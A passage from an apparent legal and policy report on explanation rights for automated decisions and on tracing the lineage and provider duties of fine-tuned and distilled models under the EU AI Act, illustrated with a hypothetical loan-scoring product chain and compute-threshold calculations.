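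Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, added practical objections. Requests for personal data take time and persistence, and mainly journalists and insiders have used them effectively. An explanation also often comes too late to help the person who asked. Edwards and Veale feared a "transparency fallacy", in which the right gives only the illusion of a remedy, much like consent to privacy policies that people never read. They wanted more attention to impact assessments before a firm uses a system, and to outside bodies that can examine the system as a whole.

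An individual explanation could reveal that the lender had entered one applicant's rent twice, which an impact assessment would not. Edwards and Veale accept that explanation rights belong among the available tools. Since they wrote, Directive (EU) 2020/1828 has made collective action easier by letting approved consumer organisations bring actions over breaches of many EU laws, including the GDPR. Such an organisation could therefore compare the explanations that hundreds of applicants received.

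Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas raised a different doubt in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). A person can know exactly what rule a model follows without knowing whether the rule is justified. Suppose the loan model lowers the score of anyone who applies after midnight. An accurate explanation would reveal this, but the applicant would also need to know why the rule exists and whether the software firm checked that it predicts repayment fairly. Selbst and Barocas therefore wanted firms to document the choices they made in building a model.

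SCL's *Automated decisions based on profiling* (2018) argued that both sides of the GDPR debate had neglected the controller's duty of accountability. But knowing the rule behind a decision is sometimes enough to challenge it. If an explanation shows that a lender used health data in a consumer credit assessment, the applicant can object without hearing the lender's reasons, because the law forbids that use.

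The most serious objection concerns the explainer's motives. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, studied methods that explain a model's output after the fact. Different methods can give different explanations of the same decision, and for a complex model there is often no agreed way to tell which is correct. A developer can use these methods to find faults in its own model because it wants the truth, but a lender facing a possible claim has a reason to choose the method or settings that make its decision look best.

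Counterfactuals are less vulnerable to this objection, because anyone with access to the model can test whether less debt would have changed the result. But the lender can still choose a true but convenient one, mentioning the card debt and leaving out that a different postcode would also have secured the loan. Bordt and colleagues' argument is even stronger in a supply chain. The software firm designs the explanation feature and wants to sell the product, so the lender may in good faith pass on an explanation designed to look reassuring, and only someone who can test the model independently would notice.

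### Scholarship on Article 86

The AI Act avoids much of the older dispute because Article 86 expressly gives people a right to an explanation after a deployer has made a decision. Scholars now debate how far the right extends and whether people can enforce it. The new literature includes Kaminski and Malgieri's chapter *The Right to Explanation in the AI Act* (2026).

*The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure* (2025), an article in a Polish law journal, finds that Article 86 is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR and could cover almost every decision that a high-risk system makes or helps to make. This is compatible with the limited effect AlgoSoc expects, because the person already has another right for many of those decisions.

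*The Right to Explanation* criticises Article 86 as weak on enforceability and accountability, and argues that explanations should fit their context. The loan chain shows one such weakness, because Article 86 gives the lender, as deployer, no matching claim against its supplier. The lender must look elsewhere in the Act, or to its contract, for what it needs.

Better explanations can also create risks, and Nannini's *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* examines this tension in the Act. A loan applicant who knew exactly how card debt affected the decision could move the debt to a relative for a week. The lender could respond by checking the figures, which is better than giving everyone a vaguer explanation.

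### Lessons for a chain of firms

A firm should decide what an explanation is for before choosing a method. An applicant who suspects an error needs the data that the model received. One who wants to reapply needs counterfactuals, and one who suspects discrimination needs results for groups of applicants. In the loan chain, the software firm chose the explanation feature long before the applicant applied. If that feature only ranks factors, the lender cannot turn the ranking into evidence about discrimination. The lender therefore has to decide what the explanations are for when it buys the product. Even then, an applicant may not know what to ask until they have seen a first explanation.

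The firm that deals with the person should not be able to use ignorance of its supplier's model as an excuse. Selbst and Powles accepted that if a technology cannot provide what the law requires, firms cannot lawfully use it. This gives the lender a reason to refuse products it cannot rerun or examine. But a legal duty cannot recreate lost information. If the software firm has closed and nobody kept the version that scored the applicant, the lender can only assess the application again by other means. A small lender may also have little power to negotiate with a large supplier, and a lender that must give some explanation may be tempted to offer a plausible guess.

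Individual explanations need documentation for regulators alongside them. A supervisor with the software firm's records and the results of 10,000 applications could find a pattern that no single refusal letter would reveal. AlgoSoc suggests that affected people might sometimes do better to ask a national court for a high-risk system's technical documentation, logs and instructions.

For the loan product, this pairing fails if the documents describe the wrong model. If the software firm tested the 8-billion-parameter teacher thoroughly and the student hardly at all, its file would look complete, but the supervisor would learn little from it about the model that refused the loan. The AI Act's documentation requirements for credit scoring also do not start until December 2027, and Edwards and Veale warned that data protection authorities often lack the staff and expertise to examine such systems.

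## Finding out which model a product is built on

A model's lineage is the list of models it was derived from, with the change made at each step. Until the lender knows the lineage of the model in its product, it cannot tell which firms owe it documents or whether the documents it receives describe the right model. Lineage also affects each firm's role under the AI Act. Whether the software firm became the provider of a new model depends on which model it started from and how much it changed that model.

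Derived models are common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Fine-tuned models made up 21% of downloads, and models with further general training made up another 16%. Models with two or more rounds of changes accounted for 7%.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026 the coding tool company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 under its own name. The launch post did not mention that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat, a developer discovered this within hours by routing the tool's traffic through a local server and reading the model's identifier, which included "kimi-k2p5-rl". The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) instead credits the discovery to Moonshot employees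 who examined the model.

Cursor confirmed the connection the same day. Its co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base in our blog". Another employee, Lee Robinson, said that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into Kimi and the rest into Cursor's own training. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. It said Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. VentureBeat still questioned whether the launch had met the attribution terms of Kimi's licence.

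Days later, Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) properly described the model's origins. Cursor had chosen Kimi K2.5 after comparing base models on coding knowledge and other measures, trained it further on mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good solutions. Cursor named Kimi in the announcement of its next release, Composer 2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor still had not disclosed the additional training data.

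Buyers cannot count on this kind of interception to find out which model a product is built on. VentureBeat reports that Cursor's previous model had blocked it and that Cursor quickly blocked it in Composer 2 as well.

### The contract

The lender has the most influence before it signs the contract. It can require the reseller to name the original model and its version, list every later change and give notice of new ones. If the reseller's statement is false, the lender has a claim for breach of contract. But the reseller may only be repeating what the software firm told it, and the lender has no contract with the software firm. Cursor's customers were in a similar position, because they were not party to the authorised arrangement with Fireworks.

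A promise about the model file is easier to check, using a cryptographic hash. This is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one weight changes the code. If the software firm and the lender calculate the same hash, the reseller passed the file on unaltered. The hash cannot show where the weights originally came from.

### The documentation page

On Hugging Face, uploaders can tag a model's documentation page, called a model card, with the name of the parent model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these tags to draw family trees from data on 1.86 million models. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 contained 147 models over five generations. The trees show only the ancestry that uploaders declared, so they leave out any firm that conceals its base model.

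Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card was, on average, about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it, and that about 30% of derivative models had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". A short card can be adequate if it links to a good one for the parent. For the loan product, a short card is a problem if it omits the software firm's own data and tests, which the parent's card cannot include.

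Few of these pages mention the AI Act. For *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) collected more than 4.2 million cards for models, datasets and applications in September 2026, soon after the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. Only 1,394 cards mentioned the Act. Of the 1,012 model cards among them, 94% included a claim of compliance or stated who was responsible for it, often in a sentence or two that did not explain how anyone had complied. One owner treated the Commission's rough indicator of 10^23 FLOP as a limit in the Act, and argued that its model was not general-purpose because training had used less.

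A card can contain what the Act requires without mentioning the Act, so these figures do not measure compliance. But only 66.4% of the 3 million models had a card at all, and the researchers did not check whether those cards contained anything useful. They also cite Mamirov and colleagues, who compared 100 model cards with the Act's documentation list for high-risk systems. The cards usually included technical details but largely lacked information on safety and interpretability. The lender needs the information on interpretability to explain a refusal.

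The developers of the original models also leave out information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 large developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models many other firms adapt, averaged 30. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing, and how people use the models.

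The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may be due to changes Wan and colleagues made to the questions and the set of companies. But some information did disappear. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. A lender should therefore save a dated copy of every card it relies on.

### The licence

A licence sometimes identifies a model's ancestor. The terms for Google's Gemma models require anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of those terms. If the loan product came with a copy, that would be good evidence that its model descends from Gemma.

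Their absence would prove little, because a model's licence can differ from that of the model it was built on. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent models and models derived from them ("children"), and found different licences in 14.98% of the pairs. Most changes were from restrictive or commercial terms towards more permissive ones. When the child of a Gemma-licensed model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has Gemma's restrictions. Some of these changes may breach the parent's licence, in which case the uploader has offered buyers rights it could not grant. Many models have no usable licence label. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite a finding by Stalnaker and colleagues that only 37.8% of models on Hugging Face declare a licence in machine-readable form.

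### Configuration and tokenizer files

A model's configuration file contains the settings that software uses to assemble the network, including the number of layers, their width and the name of the architecture. In March 2026, Rakuten (2026) announced Rakuten AI 3.0, a Japanese-language model that it said it developed by "leveraging the best from the open source community". The model details on Rakuten's card list its size and licence but no base model. Within a day, according to the Taiwanese site KOCPC, readers noticed that the configuration file listed the model type as "deepseek_v3", an architecture from the Chinese firm DeepSeek.

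That entry identifies only the architecture. Any firm can train its own weights in a published architecture, so the file does not prove that Rakuten started from DeepSeek's weights. But a buyer who sees the entry can ask Rakuten whether it did.

The tokenizer file lists the word fragments that a model can read and gives each one a number. A fine-tuned model normally keeps its parent's tokenizer, because its weights depend on that numbering. Two models with the same unusual list are therefore probably related, but not necessarily by fine-tuning. Developers also reuse tokenizers for new models, and they often give a distilled model its teacher's tokenizer so that they can train it to match the teacher's probabilities for each fragment. The tokenizer may be the only trace of the teacher in a distilled model's files, and a different tokenizer would not rule out distillation from that teacher.

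### Tests that compare weights

If both sets of weights are available, a statistical test can give much stronger evidence than labels. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models began from separate random starting weights. The method relies on the fact that reordering the units inside a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the model does. Training from a random start leaves the units in an arbitrary order, which fine-tuning normally preserves.

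The tester makes many reordered copies of the first model and measures how closely each copy resembles the second. If the models are unrelated, the original should resemble the second model no more closely than the copies do. With 99 copies, the original would then be the closest match by chance only one time in 100. Zhu and colleagues applied faster versions of this test to 21 models with the same architecture, which made 210 pairs, and detected all 69 related pairs. One of the related models was trained on a further 750 billion word fragments, more than a third of the amount used for its parent.

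Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this version by shuffling the units after fine-tuning, so Zhu and colleagues built another that first matches up the units of the two models. It also works when the architectures differ, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B from which Meta had cut the smaller Llama 3.2-3B, but its results are not exact probabilities. Neither version can show that one model was built on the other, because two models fine-tuned from the same ancestor are related too.

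A similarity figure means little without such a comparison. In January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, head of Sionic AI, suggested that Upstage, a fellow Korean company, had derived its Solar Open 100B from a Chinese model, GLM-4.5-Air. KoreaTechDesk reported that he had found 96.8% cosine similarity between the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which rescale the signals inside a network. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction. LayerNorm scales typically start at 1 and stay positive, so even unrelated lists can look alike. The lists (1.0, 1.2, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.8, 1.0) have a similarity of 97%, although the second number is the highest in one list and the lowest in the other.

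Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, called the result a statistical illusion, according to Digital Today, and that objection is sound. Kim also said that because these parameters make up about 0.0004% of the model, the other 99.9996% must be completely different. That does not follow, because Ko's comparison provides no evidence about the rest.

### Tests that compare outputs

Many buyers can only send a model inputs and read its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only this access. The tester sends random prompts to the product, a suspected parent and several unrelated control models, then counts how often the product's next word or word fragment is the same as each other model's. Suppose the product matches the suspected parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 410. If that gap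 is too large to be chance, the test reports that the product was derived from the suspected parent.

On more than 600 models, 90–95% of the derivations the test reported were real, and it found 80–90% of those that existed. Heavy fine-tuning can hide a parent model, and similar training data can make unrelated models look related. The largest models tested had 4 billion parameters, and the test assumes that nobody is trying to evade it. The lender's product returns a score instead of text, so the lender would need the reseller to let a tester query the model directly.

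The original developer may be able to prove more. A model tends to memorize text from late in training better than text from early on. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses this to check whether a suspect model's memorization follows the order of the developer's training data. In all but six of the more than 40 fine-tuned models tested, the probability of a match at least this strong arising by chance was at most about 1 in 100 million. Only someone who knows the order of the data can run this test, so the lender would need the developer's help.

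### Distilled models

Comparing two models' weights cannot show that one was the other's teacher. Zhu and colleagues define a student as independent of its teacher if the two had separate random starting weights, so a negative result is correct even if the student was distilled from that teacher. Researchers have to look for the teacher's influence on the student's behaviour instead. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, found that shared phrases were an unreliable sign of which teacher was used, but that students imitated their teachers' grammatical patterns. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) proposes a method that needs the student's weights and a list of possible teachers, but not the teachers' weights.

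Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, get better results by also using an earlier version of the student. They take text written by each possible teacher and calculate

score = ℓ(earlier version) − ℓ(student),

where ℓ is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each fragment of the text. A lower ℓ means the model predicts the text better. If ℓ falls from 1.9 to 1.4 on one teacher's text and from 1.7 to 1.6 on another's, the first teacher scores 0.5 and the second 0.1. Subtracting matters because some text is easy for any model to predict.

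The method picked the right teacher out of four for all 19 students the researchers had trained themselves. It also picked DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidates for seven public models. When the testers could see only R1's final answers, not its reasoning, the method failed on all seven.

It is harder to tell whether any of the candidates was the teacher. On the 19 students, the test was 83% accurate when the researchers had calibrated it on other students of the same teacher, but 61% accurate when the teacher was new to the test; guessing would give 50%. An outsider who does not already suspect the right teacher can therefore easily reach the wrong answer.

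The loan product is even harder to trace. Its teacher is the software firm's private model, which outsiders cannot query, and its student learned to match probabilities of refusal and approval, not to imitate text. Rawat and colleagues did not test that kind of distillation. The best evidence is the software firm's own training log. If the firm kept the teacher, an auditor can check part of the log by running a sample of the training applications through the teacher again and comparing the results with the recorded probabilities.

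Firms often start a student from an existing small model, as Rawat and colleagues did. A weight test can identify that small model but not the teacher.

### A record for the loan product

The lender should record each link in the chain on its own line. The entries below are invented and assume that the student model started from random weights.

| Link | Who changed what | When | Data | Evidence |
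|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Developer trained and released the 8-billion-parameter model | February 2026 | Web text and code, according to the developer's summary | Saved model card, licence and summary; hash of the released file |
| Fine-tuning | Software firm trained that model to assess loans | May 2026 | 240,000 past applications with known outcomes | Training log; auditor's weight test against the released file |
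| Distillation | Software firm trained a new 1-billion-parameter model to match the fine-tuned one | July 2026 | 500,000 applications with the fine-tuned model's probabilities | Training log; auditor's rerun of 1,000 applications; no weight test possible |
| Resale | Reseller renamed the product and left the weights alone | September 2026 | None | Contract; reseller's file has the same hash as the software firm's |
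| Use | Lender set the cut-off at 60 points | November 2026 | 5,000 of its own past applications | Lender's change log |

If the lender has only a supplier's word, the entry should say so. If the lender cannot establish a link, "unknown" is more useful than a guess because it shows which firm to ask next.

The lender should also store the model's hash with every decision, so it can later rerun an application on the version that scored it. If the reseller hosts the model, the lender cannot calculate the hash and must ask for a version number instead. It can check that number by submitting the same 200 test applications every week. If the scores change while the version number stays the same, the reseller has changed something without recording it.

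## Who answers for a fine-tuned or distilled general-purpose model

Once the lender knows which models its product descends from, it can ask which firm is the provider of each. The developer is the provider of the original 8-billion-parameter model. The AI Act is much less clear about whether the software firm, which changed that model and then trained another from it, is also a provider. According to a recital, firms may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models", but no article defines how large a change makes the firm a provider.

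The European Commission addressed this gap in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), whose content it approved on 18 July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, because only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and it will follow its own reading when it does. Its download page for the guidelines, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), lists no revised version. Enforcement has begun. The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI).

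### A significant change

A firm that modifies another firm's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Generality concerns the range of tasks a model can do, and capabilities concern how well it does them. The European Commission compares this rule with EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes meant to alter its original performance, purpose or type.

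The test applies only to firms other than the original developer. If the developer keeps training, fine-tuning or distilling its model after the first large training run, or pays a contractor to do so, the Commission treats every version as the same model. Under the consultation draft of the guidelines, a developer's own modifications could have created new models, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

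The final rule affects deadlines. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that a release with a new name may belong to a model that was on the market before 2 August 2025. The developer of such a model has until 2 August 2027 to comply. A software firm may not be able to tell whether the 2027 deadline applies to the model it downloaded, because that can depend on unpublished training details.

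It is also not always clear which firm made a change. If the software firm had uploaded its loan data to the developer's servers and fine-tuned the model there without holding the weights, the developer might count as the modifier, because control of the weights can be an important factor. Under the definition that Sun and colleagues propose, the change must also be to the model itself, so rewriting the prompt template or moving the cut-off score would not count.

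### One third of the original training compute

DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) criticises the phrase "significant change" as unspecific. But as a rough indicator, the Commission treats a modifier as a provider if its modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute.

For some "dense" large language models, which apply all their parameters to every word and use the common transformer architecture, the European Commission accepts the estimate

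C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training text. If the original model in the loan chain is of this kind and the developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the calculation is

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

One third of that is 2.4 × 10^23. The software firm fine-tuned the model on 240,000 past applications. At a little over 400 tokens each, they come to about 100 million tokens, so the fine-tuning took

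6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^8) = 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP.

This is less than 0.001% of the original compute. To exceed one third of the original, the firm would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, or about 12 billion loan applications.

When a firm trains all the weights, the number of parameters cancels out, so the indicator depends only on whether the firm trained on more than a third as much text as the developer did. The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same fine-tuning data takes more compute on a larger model, and a fixed threshold would therefore treat people who modify large models differently from people who modify small ones.

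Under the indicator, models of the same size still have different limits if their developers trained them on different amounts of text. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens, the limit would be 12 trillion tokens instead of 5 trillion. A firm that added 6 trillion tokens would exceed the lower limit but not the higher one.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently exceed the indicator, but Cursor's Composer 2 probably did. If Cursor's own training took about three quarters of the model's total compute, as its employee said, Cursor used about three times the compute used to train the original model, or nine times the indicator. Some of Cursor's training was reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many trial answers. It is unclear whether the compute used to generate them counts, because for models without systemic risk the Commission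 counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. But Cursor would exceed the indicator if just over one ninth of its compute counted. Cursor is therefore probably the model's provider if it supplies Composer 2 in the EU.

### When the original figure is unknown

Some developers do not publish their training compute, in which case a modifier must try to estimate it. The modifier can use the formula above, if it fits the model, or multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they reached. The European Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of up to 30%.

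If the modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, a fixed threshold applies:

- For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is one third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is one third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

For the loan model, the fixed threshold would correspond to about 700 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. The fixed threshold is usually lower than the one based on actual training compute, because most general-purpose models took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, and most models with systemic risk took more than 10^25. So if a developer keeps its compute secret, its customers can become providers with less training. This should not affect ordinary fine-tuning, which stays far below both thresholds.

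### What a modifier owes

A modifier that becomes a provider needs to document only its modification. Its copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only the data it used to make the change. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative in the EU, unless the open-source exemption applies.

The software firm in the loan chain does not owe even this much for its fine-tuned model, and neither does the developer, because it neither made nor commissioned the change. Under the Commission's reading, nobody has to document the fine-tuned version as a general-purpose model, although whoever is the provider of the high-risk product will have separate duties.

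The rules are stricter for models with systemic risk. If a firm modifies such a model enough to become its provider, the European Commission presumes that the modified model also has systemic risk. The firm must notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The Commission argues that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large change would affect the risks. It limits the documentation duties to the modification, but it does not limit these duties that way. The broader scope seems right, because a firm can't tell whether its change made a model dangerous without testing the whole model.

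A modifier can also turn an ordinary model into one with systemic risk. Suppose the original took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and another firm adds 7 × 10^24. The guidelines' annex counts the compute used to train any existing weights a model starts from, so the total is 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

### Distilled models

Distillation produces a new network, so it does not fit easily into rules about modification. The guidelines mention it only briefly, as one of the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. Their annex covers how to count the compute it uses.

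A regulator could treat the student as a modified version of the teacher and compare its training compute with one third of the teacher's. Or it could treat the student as a new model and ask whether it is general-purpose, using 10^23 FLOP as the rough threshold.

The loan product is far below both limits. Its student model has 1 billion parameters and was trained on 500,000 applications, or about 200 million tokens, so training took about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP.

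Suppose the software firm had wanted a student that could also write letters and answer questions, and had trained it on 1 trillion tokens written by the developer's original model. Training the student would take 6 × 10^21 FLOP. Generating the text would take more, about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, because the original model is larger and uses roughly two operations per parameter for each token it writes. The total therefore depends on whether the compute used to generate the text is counted.

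| Compute included | Total for the student | Above 10^23? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 10^21 FLOP | No |
| Training the student and generating its training text | 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP | No |
| All of that, plus the teacher's own training | 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP | Yes |

The annex supports the smallest total because, for a model without systemic risk, it counts only compute that directly contributes to updating that model's parameters. The European Commission's answers to common questions support the middle total, because they refer to "cumulative" compute for the 10^23 threshold and include compute used to generate training data that is not publicly accessible. Both documents leave out the teacher's own training, so this student stays below the threshold under either one.

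The student's starting weights matter too. If the software firm had made the student by cutting down the 8-billion-parameter model, the annex's rule on existing weights could add that model's full 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to the student's compute. The annex states that rule for cumulative compute, its measure for systemic risk, so it is unclear whether the rule also applies to the 10^23 threshold. But a cut-down model looks more like a modification of the original, and the new training would use less than 1% of the original's compute.

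The same would be true if the firm had started from an existing small model. A 1-billion-parameter model in the annex took about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Further training on 1 trillion tokens would add less than 1% to that, so the firm would not become the model's provider.

### When another firm owns the teacher

It makes more sense to treat the student as a new model if it started from random weights. The firm that trains the student and sells it under its own name fits the Act's definition of a provider, while the teacher's owner may not know the student exists. Excluding the teacher's training compute also makes most sense if the student counts as a separate model.

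For larger students, it matters whether distillation counts as modifying the teacher or creating a new model. Suppose a firm trains a 4-billion-parameter student on 10 trillion tokens, using 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and the teacher took 5 × 10^24. If this counts as a modification, the firm would have no obligations, because it used less than 5% of the teacher's compute. If the student counts as a new model, it passes the 10^23 threshold, and the firm would probably have to document all of it. The teacher's owner would still answer for the teacher. If the owner's terms of use prohibited distillation, the owner might have a claim against the firm, but that would not make the owner the student's provider.

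If the teacher's owner also trains the student, the Commission would probably treat the student as another version of the teacher, because the same firm developed both. Two identical students could therefore have a different legal status depending on who trained them.

Leaving out the teacher's compute matters more for models with systemic risk. A student may learn much of what a very capable teacher can do while its own total stays well below 10^25 FLOP, so it would not be presumed to have systemic risk under the Act. The Commission can still designate it individually based on its capabilities or impact, but would first have to find out about it.

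### Whether the loan-only student is general-purpose

The student model in the actual loan product returns only probabilities of refusal and approval. It cannot generate language, images or video, and its training took far less than 10^23 FLOP, so it meets neither part of the Commission's indicator.

More compute would not change this. The European Commission says that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech is not general-purpose if that is all it can do competently. It takes the same view of models that only play chess or predict the weather. The loan-only student is therefore almost certainly not a general-purpose model, and no firm owes Article 53 documentation for it.

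The teacher, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, is probably still general-purpose if it can still summarise a contract or translate a letter, even though the software firm uses it only for loans. In an earlier set of answers, the European Commission said that a model can be general-purpose even if a firm has fine-tuned it to be particularly good at one task.

The student that also writes letters is harder to classify. Its training compute is below 10^23 FLOP, but a model below that threshold can exceptionally count as general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks competently. The number of parameters is a poor guide, since the annex lists a 3.8-billion-parameter model trained with 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, below the threshold, and a 600-million-parameter model trained with 1.3 × 10^23, above it. A firm that sells such a student should test it on tasks unrelated to lending and keep the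 results.

### Models that firms host or resell unchanged

The Act imposes duties on distributors and importers of AI systems, but its rules for general-purpose models apply only to providers. The European Commission says that placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time. A cloud company that hosts a model already on the EU market, or a reseller that passes it on, therefore has no duties for the model itself. Likewise, when a developer uploads its model to a public site, the developer is the provider, not the site.

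A reseller that renames an unchanged model does not become its provider either, because it did not develop the model or have it developed. However, a company can be the provider of a system built on another firm's model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes a company that builds another firm's model into a chatbot and sells the chatbot under its own brand. The company is the provider of the chatbot, even if it only fine-tuned the model modestly and the original developer is still the model's provider.

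A firm that trains its own general-purpose model can have these duties even if it never sells the model separately. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* cites a recital under which a firm places its model on the market when it sells a system of its own that contains the model. The Commission also treats models that a firm uses internally as placed on the market if they are essential to a product for others or affect people's rights in the EU.

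A teacher model used only inside the firm is a borderline case. The product could not exist without the teacher, but the teacher does not run when the lender scores an applicant. A firm that trained such a teacher from scratch should assume that the duties apply, because the Commission's wording is broad enough to cover it.

### Developers that exclude the EU

If a developer supplies its model only outside the EU, and a software firm builds the model into a product it sells in the EU, the European Commission considers the developer the model's provider.

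The developer can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally excluding the model's distribution and use on the EU market, including as part of other firms' systems. If the software firm still puts its product on the EU market, that firm becomes the model's provider. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* treats this as a safe harbour for developers outside the EU.

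The limit on a modifier's duties would probably not help the software firm, because the firm would be responsible as the integrator of the original model. It would have to document how another company had trained the model and summarise 15 trillion tokens of text that it had never seen. Nor could it use the open-source exemption, since the Commission requires a licence that lets anyone use the model with few restrictions. The firm might also be breaching the developer's licence.

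The exclusion's effect on the actual loan product is less certain, because the 1-billion-parameter student contains none of the original weights. The software firm could argue that it never put the original model on the EU market. But it used a version of that model to train the student, and the Commission might consider that use an internal process essential to the product. Firms should therefore check a licence for territorial limits before fine-tuning, and record any limits with the model's lineage.

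### Weaknesses of the compute indicator

Training compute measures how much arithmetic a firm used, not what the model learned. If the software firm's fine-tuning made the model lose most of its other abilities, it arguably changed the model's generality significantly. Judged by the compute indicator, the change would seem insignificant, because the fine-tuning used less than 0.001% of the original compute.

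The one-third figure in the guidelines is only indicative and each case needs its own assessment, so the European Commission could in theory treat the software firm as a provider. This seems unlikely, because the Commission explains in its published answers on the guidelines that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute.

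The indicator can also overstate how much a model has changed. A firm could train a model on another 6 trillion tokens of web text much like the original data and change its behaviour very little. Quantisation requires no further training, so its share is zero even if the rounding changes some decisions. Merging the weights of two models also takes almost no compute.

The guidelines contain no rule for combining changes by different firms. Suppose one firm adds 30% of the original compute and a second firm adds another 30%. Together they have added 60%, but neither passes the one-third threshold, so possibly neither has to document its work.

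The Commission is aware that compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do, but chose it because firms can estimate it fairly easily, often before training begins. It also argues that a modification above the threshold will usually involve a lot of new data, which matters for copyright and for the public summary. It wants most firms to be able to build on existing models without heavy regulatory costs. The threshold is meant mainly for the future, when firms may use more compute for modifications.

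The duties cover only the modification, which weakens the argument about costs. The software firm would have to describe its loan data, training method and test results, which a careful firm would record anyway. But a much lower threshold would affect many people, including individuals and small research groups that share fine-tuned models online. Even those who qualified for the open-source exemption would need a copyright policy and a summary of their data. A high threshold is therefore reasonable for the copyright duties. It is harder to justify for documentation that other firms need to explain a model, because fine-tuning on a small amount of data can change how a model makes decisions.

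### Alternatives to the compute indicator

One alternative is to measure what the model can do. The European Commission has left open the possibility of using benchmarks, or standard tests, to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Sun and colleagues describe a 2025 framework by Burden and colleagues that classifies models by abilities such as comprehension, abstraction and logical reasoning.

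The same approach could apply to modifications. A firm would run the same tests before and after the change, and would become a provider if the results differed by more than a set threshold. The tests would probably detect the change in the loan model, which may have lost most of its other abilities. But somebody would have to choose the tests and the threshold. General tests might miss a change in how the model treats self-employed applicants. A firm that chose its own tests could also avoid the ones that would make it a provider, whereas compute is harder to manipulate.

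Lawmakers could also keep the one-third threshold for the copyright policy and the training summary, but require every firm that commercially supplies a modified model to give its customers a short description of the changes. Nobody would have to decide whether a change was significant for this requirement to apply. It would add a small cost for many firms whose customers never read the description.

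The gap matters less for high-risk products such as the loan scorer, because from December 2027 their providers will have to document the system whether or not the model inside it is general-purpose. It matters more for a product such as a chatbot that gives general advice about debt but plays no part in lending decisions. A company could fine-tune a model on a few thousand conversations to give such advice and sell it without having to tell buyers what it had changed, unless their contracts required it.

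## Who answers for a modified or rebranded AI system

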